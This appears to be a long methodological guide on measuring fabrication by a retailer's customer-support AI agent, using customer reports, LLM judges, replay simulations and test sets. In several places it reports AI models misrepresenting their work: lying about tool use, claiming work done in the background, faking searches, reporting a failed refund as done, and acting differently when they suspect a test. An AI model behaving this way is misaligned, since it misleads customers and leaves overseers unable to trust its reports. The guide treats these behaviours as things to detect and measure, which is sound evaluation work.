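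Doubting an answer is also different from checking it. Analysis Group (2026), an economic consulting firm, summarises a review article, co-written by some of its staff, on how people treat hallucinated advice. The article distinguishes skepticism (recognising that an answer is wrong or may need checking), verification (comparing it with another source) and reliance (using it in a decision), and notes that researchers often confuse them. A customer may doubt a 60-day return period but buy the boots without looking it up. If the retailer surveyed customers about their trust in chatbots, it would learn little about how many check the returns page.

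In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), 146 people used AI assistants to plan trips, meals, gifts and ways to learn a skill. They had 2,124 conversations and afterwards marked the answers in which they noticed hallucinations. In another 1,856 conversations, a language model played the user and outside annotators marked the hallucinations. The share of conversations with a marked hallucination was higher when the users were people.

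Wang and colleagues conclude that people are more likely to detect hallucinations, but also suggest that people provoked more of them by asking for specifics such as weather forecasts and web addresses. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the questions, the annotators and some of the assistants differed between the two groups. The study also doesn't show what share of hallucinations people notice, because nobody checked the participants' conversations for ones they had missed.

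The retailer could measure that share by planting errors. Suppose testers hold ordinary support conversations with a version of the agent that gives them 200 known fabrications, and afterwards mark every answer they think is wrong. If they mark 40 of the 200, they noticed 20%, with a 95% interval of 15% to 26%. Real customers would probably notice fewer, because they aren't looking for errors. Even Lumivate's annotators, who were looking for errors and could see every tool call, missed some.

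### Why people who notice say nothing

In the conversations that Wang and colleagues collected, people rarely criticised the assistant. About 72% of the conversations contained no feedback on its answers, 25% contained only positive feedback, and 3.3% contained any negative feedback. Yet in questionnaires afterwards, the same people gave less than full marks for practical usefulness in 41% of conversations. The two figures don't measure the same thing, since an only partly practical plan isn't necessarily wrong, but people expressed much of their dissatisfaction only when asked.

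The simulated users gave positive feedback in 99.6% of their conversations and never gave purely negative feedback. A company therefore can't use simulated customers like these to predict how many real customers will complain.

Customers of a live service don't have to answer questionnaires, and in T-Tech's trial fewer than one in ten gave a rating.

Customers who notice an error may react in ways the retailer never sees. *How inaccurate AI shopping advice can weaken customer trust* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports an experiment in which 590 consumers from 15 European countries each read a short scenario where an AI assistant recommended a product. The average score for "expectation violation", the sense that the assistant had let them down, was 4.48 when the recommendation was hallucinated and 2.18 when it was accurate.

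Participants with a stronger sense of failure did more checking and lost more trust. Those who lost more trust were less willing to use the assistant again or buy the product, and more likely to criticise it to others. Any of these reactions could hurt the retailer without anyone reporting the error. The participants were self-selected and reacted to written scenarios, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have noticed the error in a live chat, or what they would then have done.

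The same project included interviews with 25 consumers, who generally cared less about an apology than about changes that would prevent another false answer. The retailer might therefore get more reports if it told customers what it had fixed, though the study didn't test this.

### How staff classify a report

Customers who complain about the result of a fabrication often don't know there was one. For example, an agent might tell a customer that her refund is on its way even though the refund tool returned an error. When she writes three weeks later to ask where the refund is, staff will treat her message as a payment problem unless someone looks up the earlier conversation.

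App-store reviews are just as hard to sort. For *My AI is Lying to Me*, Massenon, Gambo and colleagues collected about 3 million reviews of 90 AI apps, written between 2022 and 2024. They narrowed these to about 350,000 by searching for words connected with AI, then to about 20,000 by searching for phrases such as "made up" and "bot is lying". Only about 1.75% of the reviews flagged this way reported a hallucination. If that share holds for all 20,000, about 350 reviews reported one, or one in 8,600 of the original 3 million.

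The true number is probably higher, because a complaint like "they promised my money back and it never came" contains none of the listed phrases. The 1.75% is also uncertain, because the researchers give two accounts of how they chose the 1,000 reviews they read. In one, they took the reviews their software ranked as most likely to report a hallucination. In the other, they drew reviews at random within each category of app. Only the second method could support an estimate for all 20,000.

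Of the hallucinations users reported, 38% were factual errors, 25% were nonsense or off-topic answers, and 15% were invented information. The retailer wouldn't count most of the nonsense as fabrication. In the examples given, a travel guide called Paris the capital of England and a recipe app invented a spice called "solar-salt". People can recognise errors like these without looking anything up, so obvious mistakes are probably overrepresented in reviews.

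### Accounting for the whole gap

Suppose the retailer's customers notice a fabrication in 20% of the 30,000 conversations that contain one, and report 5% of those they notice. They would then notice 6,000 and report 300. The other 900 reports would concern something else, such as a late parcel or a correct answer the customer didn't like. The sampling example used 840 justified complaints, but using 300 instead would lower its estimate of the true rate by only about 0.05 percentage points.

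The retailer can now get from the judge's total to the customers' total:

| | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Flagged by the judge | 51,600 |
| Less the judge's false alarms | −29,100 |
| Plus fabrications the judge missed | +7,500 |
| **Contain a fabrication** | **30,000** |
| Less fabrications the customer didn't notice | −24,000 |
| Less fabrications the customer noticed but didn't report | −5,700 |
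| **Valid reports** | **300** |
| Plus reports about something else | +900 |
| **Reported by customers** | **1,200** |

The judge flagged 50,400 more conversations than customers reported. The judge's errors account for 21,600 of that difference (29,100 false alarms minus 7,500 misses), or 43%. Customers account for the other 28,800 (29,700 fabrications they didn't report minus 900 reports about something else), or 57%. A manager who trusted only the customers would dismiss nearly every flag as a false alarm, and one who trusted only the judge would think customers had overlooked about 50,000 fabrications. If the true rate is 3%, the retailer should expect both this many flags and this few reports.

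Other companies' judges also raise false alarms. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which includes a simulation of ChatGPT traffic, plays down increases in some categories, partly because the company's judge for fabricated facts is known to have lower precision.

In the retailer's case, customers report 1% of the fabricating conversations. If the retailer knew that percentage, it could divide the 300 valid reports by it to get 30,000 fabricating conversations. But the same 300 reports would imply a true fabrication rate of 6% if customers reported 0.5% of these conversations, or 1.5% if they reported 2%. The retailer can't tell which percentage is right without a separate estimate of the true rate, so the reports can't replace human review.

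### Fewer reports, more errors

A company might accept that the report rate is far too low and still use it to see whether the agent is improving. This works only if customers keep noticing and reporting the same share of fabrications. Suppose an update makes the agent's mistakes more common but also harder to notice:

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 3% | 4% |
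| Conversations with a fabrication | 30,000 | 40,000 |
| Share that customers notice | 20% | 12% |
| Noticed | 6,000 | 4,800 |
| Valid reports (5% of those noticed) | 300 | 240 |
| Conversations the judge flags | 51,600 | 58,800 |

The agent fabricates in a third more conversations, but valid reports fall by a fifth, from 300 to 240. A fall that large is unlikely to be due to chance, so even a manager who ran a statistical test would conclude that the agent had improved. The judge's flags do rise, but by only 14%.

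Customers may notice a smaller share of fabrications if the new agent writes more fluently or adds a help-page link that few customers open. Repairs can also reduce reports more sharply than the true rate. If engineers use complaints to eliminate half the fabrications that customers notice, valid reports drop by half, to 150. The true rate drops only from 3.0% to 2.7%, because the 24,000 conversations with unnoticed fabrications remain.

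The number of reports can also change even if the agent's error rate doesn't. If the retailer puts a report button next to every answer and 10% of customers who notice an error press it, valid reports double from 300 to 600. Reports also arrive late. If only 60% of the 300 valid reports about May's conversations arrive by the end of May, the retailer will see 180 at that point. The latest month will therefore tend to look better than earlier ones unless the retailer counts each month's reports after the same waiting time.

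### Signals from customers who don't report

Customers who don't complain may still behave in ways that suggest an error. They may correct the agent, rephrase the question, ask for a person, open the returns page right after an answer about returns, or come back a few days later with the same problem. The retailer can find these implicit signals in its logs without asking customers to do anything.

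Each signal can also appear when the agent has made no error. Participants in the study by Wang and colleagues usually worked towards a plan step by step, averaging 4.4 messages per conversation, so a follow-up question is normal. Anger is also a poor signal, because the tone was neutral in 95% of the conversations and impolite in only 0.14%.

The retailer should therefore test each signal against reviewed conversations, just as it tests the judge. Suppose 30,000 of a million conversations contain a fabrication, and customers come back within a week about the same topic after 15% of those conversations and 5% of the clean ones. Customers would then return after 4,500 fabricating conversations and 48,500 clean ones, so only 8.5% of the returns would follow a fabrication. Among the conversations without a return, 2.7% would contain one. The retailer can't use returns to count fabrications,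 but reviewers who check the conversations that preceded a return will find about three times as many fabrications per hour as they would in the rest.

When customers correct the agent in the chat, they say what is wrong, so the retailer should report these corrections separately from complaints. A program can search for messages that contradict the agent's previous answer, and reviewers can check whether the customer or the agent was right. Adding these corrections to the report rate would make it jump in the month the search began.

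### Reconciling reports and flags

To find out why the judge and the customers disagree, the retailer compares them conversation by conversation:

1. Link every report to its conversation and evidence record. Keep reports without a match on a separate list.
2. Run the judge on all 1,200 reported conversations. At 2.6 cents each, this costs about $31.
3. Draw a random sample of flagged conversations that nobody reported. The 230 flagged conversations already reviewed for the two-group estimate will do, because on average only about one of them will have a report.
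4. Have reviewers label both sets in one shuffled list, without seeing the complaints or the judge's verdicts.
5. Once the labels are final, show the reviewers the complaint and the judge's reasons, and have them give every disagreement one cause.

Suppose the judge flags 240 of the 300 conversations with valid reports, or 80%, since fabrications that customers notice are probably a little easier to detect. It also flags 27 of the other 900, or 3%. It therefore passes 933 of the reported conversations. The reviewers might sort the disagreements as follows:

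| Disagreement | Cause | Cases | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported, but the judge passed it (933) | The judge missed a fabrication | 60 | Use the case to improve the judge |
| | The help page or account data was wrong | 180 | Correct the source |
| | The agent left something out or broke a rule | 90 | Rewrite the agent's rules |
| | The agent was right | 240 | Make the answer clearer if many customers misread it |
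| | The complaint wasn't about the agent's statements | 363 | Send it to the right team |
| Flagged, but not reported (sample of 230) | The agent fabricated, with no sign that the customer noticed | 88 | Contact the customer if the error is serious |
| | The agent fabricated, and the customer objected in the chat or came back | 12 | Make reporting easier |
| | The judge misread evidence that supports the answer | 95 | Correct the judge's instructions |
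| | The judge counted an omission or a broken rule as a fabrication | 35 | Correct the judge's instructions |

The counts in the upper and lower halves of the table can't be added directly, because the reported conversations are a complete set, while each sampled flag represents about 223 flagged conversations. The 88 fabrications that apparently went unnoticed therefore represent around 19,600 conversations, but the count of 60 that the judge missed in reported conversations needs no scaling.

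The judge and the customer can also appear to agree when they object to different things. In the 27 conversations where the judge flagged an answer but the customer complained about something else, a simple comparison would count the complaint as confirmation of the flag. Reviewers should check that both refer to the same statement.

The logs rarely show whether a customer who didn't report an error noticed it. The retailer can ask when it contacts customers to correct serious errors. It should start with an open question, such as whether anything in the conversation turned out to be wrong, and mention the error only afterwards, because people readily agree that something was wrong when someone suggests it, as the volunteers in *DialFork* did. Customers may notice serious errors more often than minor ones, so their answers won't show how often customers notice fabrications in general.

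### When the customer is right and the judge is wrong

A judge checks the agent's answer against the evidence record, but a customer can check it against what actually happened. If the delivery firm's system wrongly shows a parcel as delivered, the agent will say it was delivered and the judge will pass the answer, but the customer will know it never arrived. Similarly, a refund tool may report success before the bank rejects the payment. In both cases the record supports the false answer, so the retailer logs a source error and doesn't count it in the fabrication rate.

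Customers can also catch fabrications that the judge overlooks. The judge in the earlier example missed two swapped digits in an order number, but a customer with the confirmation email open could see the difference. If the agent looks up someone else's order for a tent, every detail may match the tool's output, and only the customer can say immediately that she never bought one.

After reviewers finish labelling reported conversations, they should also check sources outside the evidence record. Phoning the warehouse about every sampled answer would take too long, but it is practical for the few hundred complaints that depend on what happened to a parcel or a payment.

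User reports are especially useful for finding errors in source documents. When a help page is out of date, the agent repeats the same false statement to everyone who asks. If 40,000 conversations quote the old return period and one customer in a thousand complains, the retailer gets 40 complaints about the same page. The judge won't flag any of these answers for the return period, because it treats the page as correct.

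User reports can also reveal rare but severe errors. Suppose 100 conversations a month contain a critical fabrication, such as a false statement that an insole is latex-free. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would catch at least one of them in only about one month in ten. If ten of the 100 customers complain, the retailer can start looking for the cause in the first month. Staff should read complaints about injuries, large sums or lost accounts on the day they arrive, instead of waiting for the monthly comparison.

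Finally, customers don't know the retailer's list of error types, so they sometimes report something that isn't on it. For example, several might complain that the agent gave them another company's phone number. The reviewers can then add invented contact details to their list of examples and check whether the judge detects them. To estimate how common such errors are, they should search the random sample rather than count complaints, which also depend on how annoying the error was.

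### OpenAI's tests on conversations that users flagged

Reported conversations also make a good test set for new versions of an agent. OpenAI collects ChatGPT conversations in which users of its earlier models flagged a factual error, removes identifying details and has newer models answer them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) lists these "User Flagged Failures" as one of three deliberately difficult sets. One of the others contains conversations that depend heavily on facts, and the other contains difficult medical, legal and financial questions. A model with web access grades each claim and each response, as in OpenAI's earlier factuality tests.

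OpenAI's July card for GPT-5.6 added a more specific measure, whether the new model repeats the error the user flagged. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the same two measures, the share of responses with any error and the share that repeat the flagged one. The August results come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers updated versions of the July models.

| 2026 | Model tested | Compared with | Result on user-flagged conversations |
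|---|---|---|---|
| May | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 | Slightly fewer errors, and significantly fewer repeats of the flagged error |
| August | GPT-5.6 Sol (updated) | GPT-5.5 Instant | Error rates about 60% lower |
| August | GPT-5.6 Luna (updated) | GPT-5.5 Instant | Error rates about 30% lower |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Substantially fewer errors, and significantly fewer repeats |
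| September | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna | Substantially fewer errors, and fewer repeats |

Each conversation is in the set because an earlier model failed on it and a user noticed, so these results don't measure how often ChatGPT gets facts wrong in ordinary use. OpenAI says in the Astra card that it expects error rates on the set to be much higher than in production, and warns against reading them as production rates. The figures in its December 2025 card, by contrast, came from OpenAI's tests on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations.

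Comparing two models takes fewer conversations on a difficult set. If a new model halves an error rate of 3%, testers need about 1,500 representative conversations per model for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If it halves an error rate of 40% on a difficult set, they need only about 80 per model. OpenAI says its difficult sets are meant to provide a sensitive signal for research.

Testing on conversations that users flagged can also favor the newer model. Suppose two equally reliable models each get 10 of 100 conversations wrong, with four in common. If testers use only the ten that the old model got wrong, the new one will fail on four of them and appear to make 60% fewer errors. Having the old model answer again reduces this bias, because it will get some of them right the second time, but doesn't remove it if the model tends to repeat its mistakes. OpenAI doesn't say which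 earlier models produced the flagged conversations, so the size of the effect in its results is unclear.

How users choose which conversations to flag is unlikely to explain all of the improvement. In August, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol's error rate was also about 60% lower on the two sets that users hadn't flagged. For GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI announced a 52.5% reduction on medical, legal and financial questions, which was larger than the reduction on flagged conversations.

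The retailer can build a similar set from its 300 valid reports a month, storing each conversation with its evidence record. It should set aside a random half of these conversations, as with the judge's test set, before engineers use the rest to repair the agent. It should also add fabrications found in the random human review, because a set built only from complaints leaves out the errors that customers don't notice.

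## Estimating the rate before release

A test set built from old failures shows whether a new version of the agent repeats known mistakes, but not how often it will fabricate once customers use it. The retailer has four ways to estimate that rate for a version no customer has met:

| Method | What it predicts best | What it can't predict |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying logged conversations | The agent's next reply to a real customer | How the customer would have responded to that reply |
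| Simulated customers | Errors that build up over a whole conversation | What real customers ask, and how often |
| Questions with known answers | Whether the agent admits that it doesn't know | How often customers ask such questions |
| Testers who pose as customers | Faults anywhere in the finished system, including the website | Rare errors, because people can hold only a few hundred conversations |

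### Replaying logged conversations

In a replay, software cuts off a stored conversation after one of the customer's messages and has the new agent write the next reply. The software can't use the rest of the conversation, because the customer was answering the old agent. When the new agent calls a tool, the software returns the result stored in the evidence record.

This works as long as the new agent makes the same tool calls as the old one. If the new agent looks up a delivery date that the old one never requested, the log has no result for it. The retailer can then run the tool on a copy of its order system, restored to the time of the conversation, or have a language model write a plausible result. It shouldn't drop these conversations, because they are the ones in which the two agents behave differently. The new agent may also repeat something the old one fabricated earlier in the conversation,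 such as a 60-day return period, even if it would never have invented the figure itself.

Replay gives a rate per reply. To estimate the new version's rate per conversation, the retailer can replay both versions on the same openings and scale the old version's live conversation rate by the ratio of their reply rates. Suppose 0.75% of the old version's replies and 0.50% of the new version's contain a fabrication, a ratio of two-thirds. Reviewers found fabrications in 3.0% of the old version's live conversations, so the forecast for the new version is 2.0%. This assumes that fabrications cluster within conversations as before and that replay distorts both versions' rates equally. With separate samples, an 80% chance of detecting this difference would take about 15,600 replies from each version, so a judge has to read most of them.

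A company launching its first agent can replay customers' chats with human staff, although people may write differently to a machine.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested replay at OpenAI on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They picked random user messages from conversations with an earlier model, kept each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searched these replies for new kinds of misbehavior. A language model with fixed instructions then checked them for 20 known kinds, and the team used the resulting rates as its forecast. After the release, the team graded real conversations with the new model in the same way.

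The team settled its main forecasts for GPT-5.4 after the model's release but before looking at the results. The table shows the five kinds of behavior closest to the retailer's problem. "Calculator hacking" means using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched.

| Cases per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
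| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Misrepresenting work completion | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Claiming background work | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lies about tools would triple. It also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by more than half, but they rose by a fifth. The team first entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 by mistake. With that figure, the forecast would at least have been right about the direction of the change.

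This category is also much narrower than the retailer's definition. A reply counts only if the model's private reasoning indicates that the information isn't true, which excludes confident guesses. The observed rate of 0.32% of replies is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT makes unsupported statements.

Across all 20 kinds of misbehavior, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2. But among the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts were closer than that assumption in eight. Over three releases, they predicted the direction of such changes 84% of the time. The retailer should likewise compare any forecast with the current agent's rate, which it can use as a prediction without extra work.

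To find out where the errors came from, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on openings from its own live conversations. The simulated and live rates should have matched, so any gap was due to the test environment. This gap caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects that its test software generated replies differently from the live service, and says it has since fixed this. The retailer can run the same check on its current agent before relying on a replay of the new one.

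OpenAI published the results of such a check in its July 2026 card for GPT-5.6. When it replayed GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own conversations, the simulated and real rates of misaligned behavior differed by a median factor of 1.5, enough to make a true rate of 3% look like 2% or 4.5%. About half of the categories were at least that far off. This figure doesn't compare forecasts for GPT-5.6 with its real rates after release. OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 either, because it had since changed the simulation software too much.

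OpenAI warns that its judge for fabricated facts has lower precision, which affects both the simulated rate and the live rate. If false alarms make up much of each, the two rates can agree closely and both be far too high.

Tools make replay harder. For coding tasks, Williams and colleagues had a language model write the tool results and tested how realistic they were. They asked another model to pick the real continuation from a pair, one real and one simulated. At first, it wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator could use the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool results and read-only network access.

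In September, OpenAI simulated GPT-6 Astra on 54,218 internal coding tasks, and the simulated version passed as real 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. An agent that suspects a test may be more careful than it would be with customers. Astra had 53% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol overall and about 57% fewer when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model showed this awareness, so it made little difference to the comparison.

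### Simulated customers

A language model can also play the customer for a whole conversation. The retailer gives it a goal, the facts a customer would know and an instruction to reveal details only when asked. The agent works on a test copy of the shop's systems, where it can issue refunds and fill carts without consequences. Testing whole conversations exposes errors that testing single replies can't. For example, the agent may report a failed refund as complete and later advise the customer on how to spend the refunded money.

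The simulated customers' goals should come from a random sample of real conversations, because a model asked to invent customers will also invent what they want. Even with real goals, simulated customers may be more patient and easier to please than real ones, as they were in Wang and colleagues' study.

τ-bench, a well-known test of this kind, connects an agent to a database and a simulated user. Zhang and colleagues, who built *MIRAGE-Bench*, point out that such tests mainly measure whether the agent completes its task. An agent could exchange the right boots, invent a refund time along the way and still complete the task, so even the best τ-bench score doesn't show that an agent rarely fabricates.

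In October 2026, Burdisso and colleagues used simulated conversations to study what they call procedural hallucination, in which an agent departs from its required steps, though everything it says may be true. They built *DialFork* from STAR, an older collection of conversations in which people played assistants and users. It covers 24 tasks, such as booking a hotel or reporting bank fraud. Two copies of a language model got the same instructions as STAR's human players and held 2,134 conversations that followed the procedure.

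The team then reran each conversation with the same random seed, so that it began the same way. At one of four points, the software gave the agent a hidden instruction to follow the wrong procedure, skip or repeat steps, pursue a different goal, or add a competing goal. The four instructions and four points gave 16 faulty versions of each conversation, for 36,278 conversations in all.

The study's 30 volunteers checked 428 of these, from five of the tasks, and rated how well the agent followed its steps on a scale from 0 to 100. For the first three types of fault, the average rating was 14 when the fault began with the agent's first message and 58 when it began at the last of the four points. Unaltered conversations averaged 94. The volunteers located the start of the fault to within one of the agent's messages in 77% of cases, so the faults mostly appeared where the team had planted them.

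The main results concern methods for detecting such faults:

| Detector | Faulty conversations flagged | Average error in locating the fault | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple statistical models of the usual order of steps | 93–95% | 1.9–2.2 messages | 12–16% |
| Five language models that read the whole conversation | 72–83% | 4.5–6.5 messages | 10–30% |
| The same models, given the written procedure | 93–97% | 1.8–2.6 messages | 17–82% |

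These figures suggest that the retailer should give its judge the written procedure and then check for false alarms. Even with a false-alarm rate of 12%, a detector would flag about 116,000 of the retailer's 970,000 clean conversations a month. The figures don't show how often any agent departs from its procedure, because 16 of every 17 conversations behind them are faulty by design.

The retailer would usually log a skipped step as a broken rule. But in one of the paper's examples, a customer who wants to view an apartment gives his name, and the agent replies that the viewing is booked, without asking which apartment. If the agent had made no booking, its reply would also be a fabrication.

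### Questions with known answers

For the third method, staff write questions and record the correct answer to each from the help pages. A good set also includes questions the pages don't cover, such as whether the shop will re-sole boots bought elsewhere. For these, the agent should say it doesn't know or offer to pass the customer to a person. Staff should report results for the two groups separately and count unnecessary refusals, since an agent that declined every question would have a fabrication rate of zero.

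*MIRAGE-Bench* tests agents at similar moments. Zhang and colleagues ran agents on office, web and programming tasks, stopped them just before a likely mistake and saved everything they could see. Each model then had to choose the next step. In one case, an agent had asked a colleague to approve deleting some files. The colleague replied with an unexpected question, and the agent answered "1-2 weeks", a figure that appeared nowhere in the information it had.

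The models that completed the whole test in 2025 had hallucination rates of 29% to 44%, and of 32% to 50% on questions outside the agent's information. All of these models are now old, and the judge agreed with people on only 76% of 160 sampled cases.

Newer models can differ greatly on such tests. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra tasks that required a web search when no search tool was available. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol failed to mention the missing tool ten times as often as Astra did. The retailer can run a similar test by switching off its tracking tool and asking the agent where a parcel is.

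### Testers who pose as customers

A retailer can test an agent the way shops have long tested their service, by hiring people to pose as customers. Each tester gets an account with a real order and a task from an ordinary past conversation, then uses the chat window as any customer would. Testers can catch faults that the other methods miss, such as a website that cuts off the end of an answer. They shouldn't try to trick the agent, because the retailer wants to know how it treats ordinary customers.

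The drawback is the small sample. If 20 testers hold 15 conversations each and reviewers find fabrications in nine of the 300, the estimated rate is 3%, with a 95% interval of 1.6% to 5.6%. The real uncertainty is larger because each tester has a particular way of asking. At ten minutes a conversation and $20 an hour, the testers would cost $1,000, not including the review.

Consumer groups, journalists and companies considering a vendor's agent can use the same method once they can access the chat. Without the evidence record, they can compare answers only with public pages and their own orders, so they will miss unsupported statements that happen to be true. One visitor's questions were enough to start the case against Aesthetify, but not to estimate how often its chatbot was wrong.

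Outsiders generally can't see private conversations, as OpenAI notes, but they can replay public ones. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Across three models, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. WildChat's conversations are general, so they would be a poor source of questions for a shop's agent.

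### From a test rate to a live rate

Test sets contain far more hard cases than live traffic does, which probably accounts for part of the gap between T-Tech's offline and live rates. Williams and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 produced disallowed violent content in 16.9% of replies to difficult prompts but 0.014% of live replies. For disallowed sexual content, the rates were 6.7% and 0.11%. The test rate was about 1,200 times the live rate for violent content and about 60 times for sexual content, so no single factor converts test rates into live rates.

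The overall rate also depends on the mix of test cases. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, GPT-4o hallucinated in 59% of the cases with an impossible goal and in none of those with a distracting pop-up. Its overall rate of 34% would have been lower if Zhang and colleagues had included more pop-up cases.

Many tests also consist of one question and one answer, so they leave out failed tool calls, changes to the cart and earlier mistakes that the agent might build on. Replay from a random point in a conversation includes this history. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating further messages, but the retailer would still need whole conversations to measure directly how many of them contain a fabrication.

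Repeatedly tuning an agent on the same test questions makes its test error rate lower than its live rate. Suppose customers ask 2,000 different questions equally often, and the agent gets 200 of them wrong. A random test set of 100 contains ten of these on average. If engineers repair only those ten, the test rate falls from 10% to zero, while the live rate falls from 10% to 9.5%. Choosing the version with the best test result has a similar effect. If 20 versions all have a true error rate of 5% and each answers 200 questions, the lowest measured rate will average about 2.4% by luck. As with the judge, the final test needs questions that nobody has used for repairs or selection.

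The retailer can correct for the mix of topics by weighting each topic's test rate by its share of live traffic, as with a stratified sample. Suppose the new agent holds 600 test conversations, 200 on each topic:

| Topic | With a fabrication | Test rate | Share of live traffic | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders and delivery | 4 | 2% | 60% | 1.2% |
| Returns and refunds | 12 | 6% | 30% | 1.8% |
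| Product questions | 30 | 15% | 10% | 1.5% |

The unweighted rate is 46 out of 600, or 7.7%, while the weighted estimate is 4.5%, with a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points.

Test cases may still be harder than live ones within a topic. Suppose half of the test conversations about returns concern something the help pages don't cover, compared with a tenth of live ones. If the agent fabricates in 10% of the uncovered cases and 2% of the covered ones, its rate for returns is 6% in the test but should be 2.8% live, which lowers the overall estimate to about 3.5%. Weighting can't correct for questions that the test leaves out, such as those about a service the shop has just introduced.

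The retailer might also run its old agent on the same test, then multiply the new agent's test rate by the ratio of the old agent's live rate to its test rate. Williams and colleagues tried a similar correction, fitting the relationship between rates on difficult prompts and live rates for three earlier models. GPT-5.4 passed every difficult prompt about non-violent crime, so this method forecast 0.7 violations per 100,000 replies. The live rate was 11.4. Replaying ordinary conversations had given a forecast of 12.0.

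## Tracking the rate over time and reporting it

Once a new version is talking to customers, the retailer can check its forecast against real conversations. It then repeats the measurement every week, because the agent, the help pages and the customers' questions keep changing.

### The weekly routine

1. Draw 25,000 of the week's roughly 230,000 conversations at random, across all seven days, and run the judge on them.
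2. Have two people review 250 of these, about 58 that the judge flagged and 192 that it passed.
3. Rerun the judge on the 4,000 labelled conversations from the calibration sample.
4. Record every change that week to the agent, its rules and tools, the help pages and the judge.

At the prices assumed earlier, the first step costs $650, the second $500 to $3,300 and the third $104. A single week's reviews give the rate only to within about 1.4 percentage points, so the retailer publishes a rate based on four weeks of reviews, which has a margin of 0.7 points.

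The retailer keeps the judge unchanged throughout. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends recording the provider, model name, version and numerical precision, and rerunning a fixed set of items whenever any of these changes. If the retailer rents its judge from an AI provider, it usually can't control the precision, so the judge may change even when the retailer changes nothing.

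### Has the agent changed, or the judge?

A small change in the judge can look like a large change in the agent. If the judge's specificity falls from 97% to 96%, its flag rate rises from 5.16% to 6.13%, and a correction that still assumes 97% estimates the true rate at 4.3% instead of 3.0%.

Rerunning the judge on the labelled conversations shows the cause, because the agent's answers in them never change. If the judge is responsible, flags on the 3,880 clean conversations would rise from 116 to about 155. An unchanged judge may give a few different verdicts on a second reading, but about as many flags should disappear as appear. If 55 clean conversations gained a flag and 16 lost one, the judge has almost certainly changed. With only 200 clean conversations, the same proportional increase would be from six flags to eight, which could easily be chance.

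Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tested this idea on streams of 1,200 chatbot answers. After every fifth answer, the judge also scored one of 200 older answers that people had already rated. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the scores on these older answers made the change detectable in all 60 runs. With 50 older answers, scored a quarter as often, the change was detectable in only four runs.

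Li also gave the judge a stricter prompt, which lowered its scores and made the answers seem worse. The monitoring software attributed the drop to the judge if scores on the older answers triggered an alarm before the main stream did, or within 300 items afterwards. This attribution was correct in 110 of 120 runs.

Rerunning old conversations can't show whether the judge is accurate on new ones. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged judge can come to agree with people less often because the conversations have changed. Suppose the retailer's judge wrongly flags 7.5% of clean conversations about products and 2.5% of other clean ones. If a new range of tents raises product questions from 10% to 30% of traffic, the judge's overall false-alarm rate rises from 3% to 4%, but rerunning the old conversations would show no change.

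The weekly human reviews catch this because they come from current traffic, but the Rogan–Gladen correction doesn't. The retailer therefore has to remeasure the judge's errors after any major change to the agent, the help pages or the mix of questions.

### Replacing the judge

Eventually the provider will withdraw the model used as the judge, or a better one will appear. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested whether newer judges are stricter, as is commonly believed. Old and new versions of three models scored the same research proposals. The new Qwen was more lenient, while the new Gemma was stricter on a specially built test set but not clearly stricter on the wider pool. The new Mistral gave 93% of proposals the same score, though its written comments still varied between proposals. On code reviews, the same Mistral version's scores still separated good from bad,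 so a company has to test a new judge on its own material.

Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls to the judge before the judge scores anything important. If its scores no longer distinguish between items, the company shouldn't use it. If it ranks items differently, the company has to rescore the old items. If it is only stricter or more lenient overall, the company only needs to recalibrate it.

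The retailer runs both judges on the same 100,000 random conversations for a month, and reviewers read some from each group:

| Verdicts | Conversations | Estimated to contain a fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges flag | 2,800 | 2,100 |
| Only the old judge flags | 2,360 | 150 |
| Only the new judge flags | 1,205 | 450 |
| Neither flags | 93,635 | 300 |

The new judge, which has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 98.5%, flags 4.0% of conversations, while the old one flags 5.2%. A chart that switched from the old judge to the new one would show a sudden improvement even though the true rate had not changed. Correcting each judge's flag rate for its own error rates gives the true rate of 3.0% in both cases.

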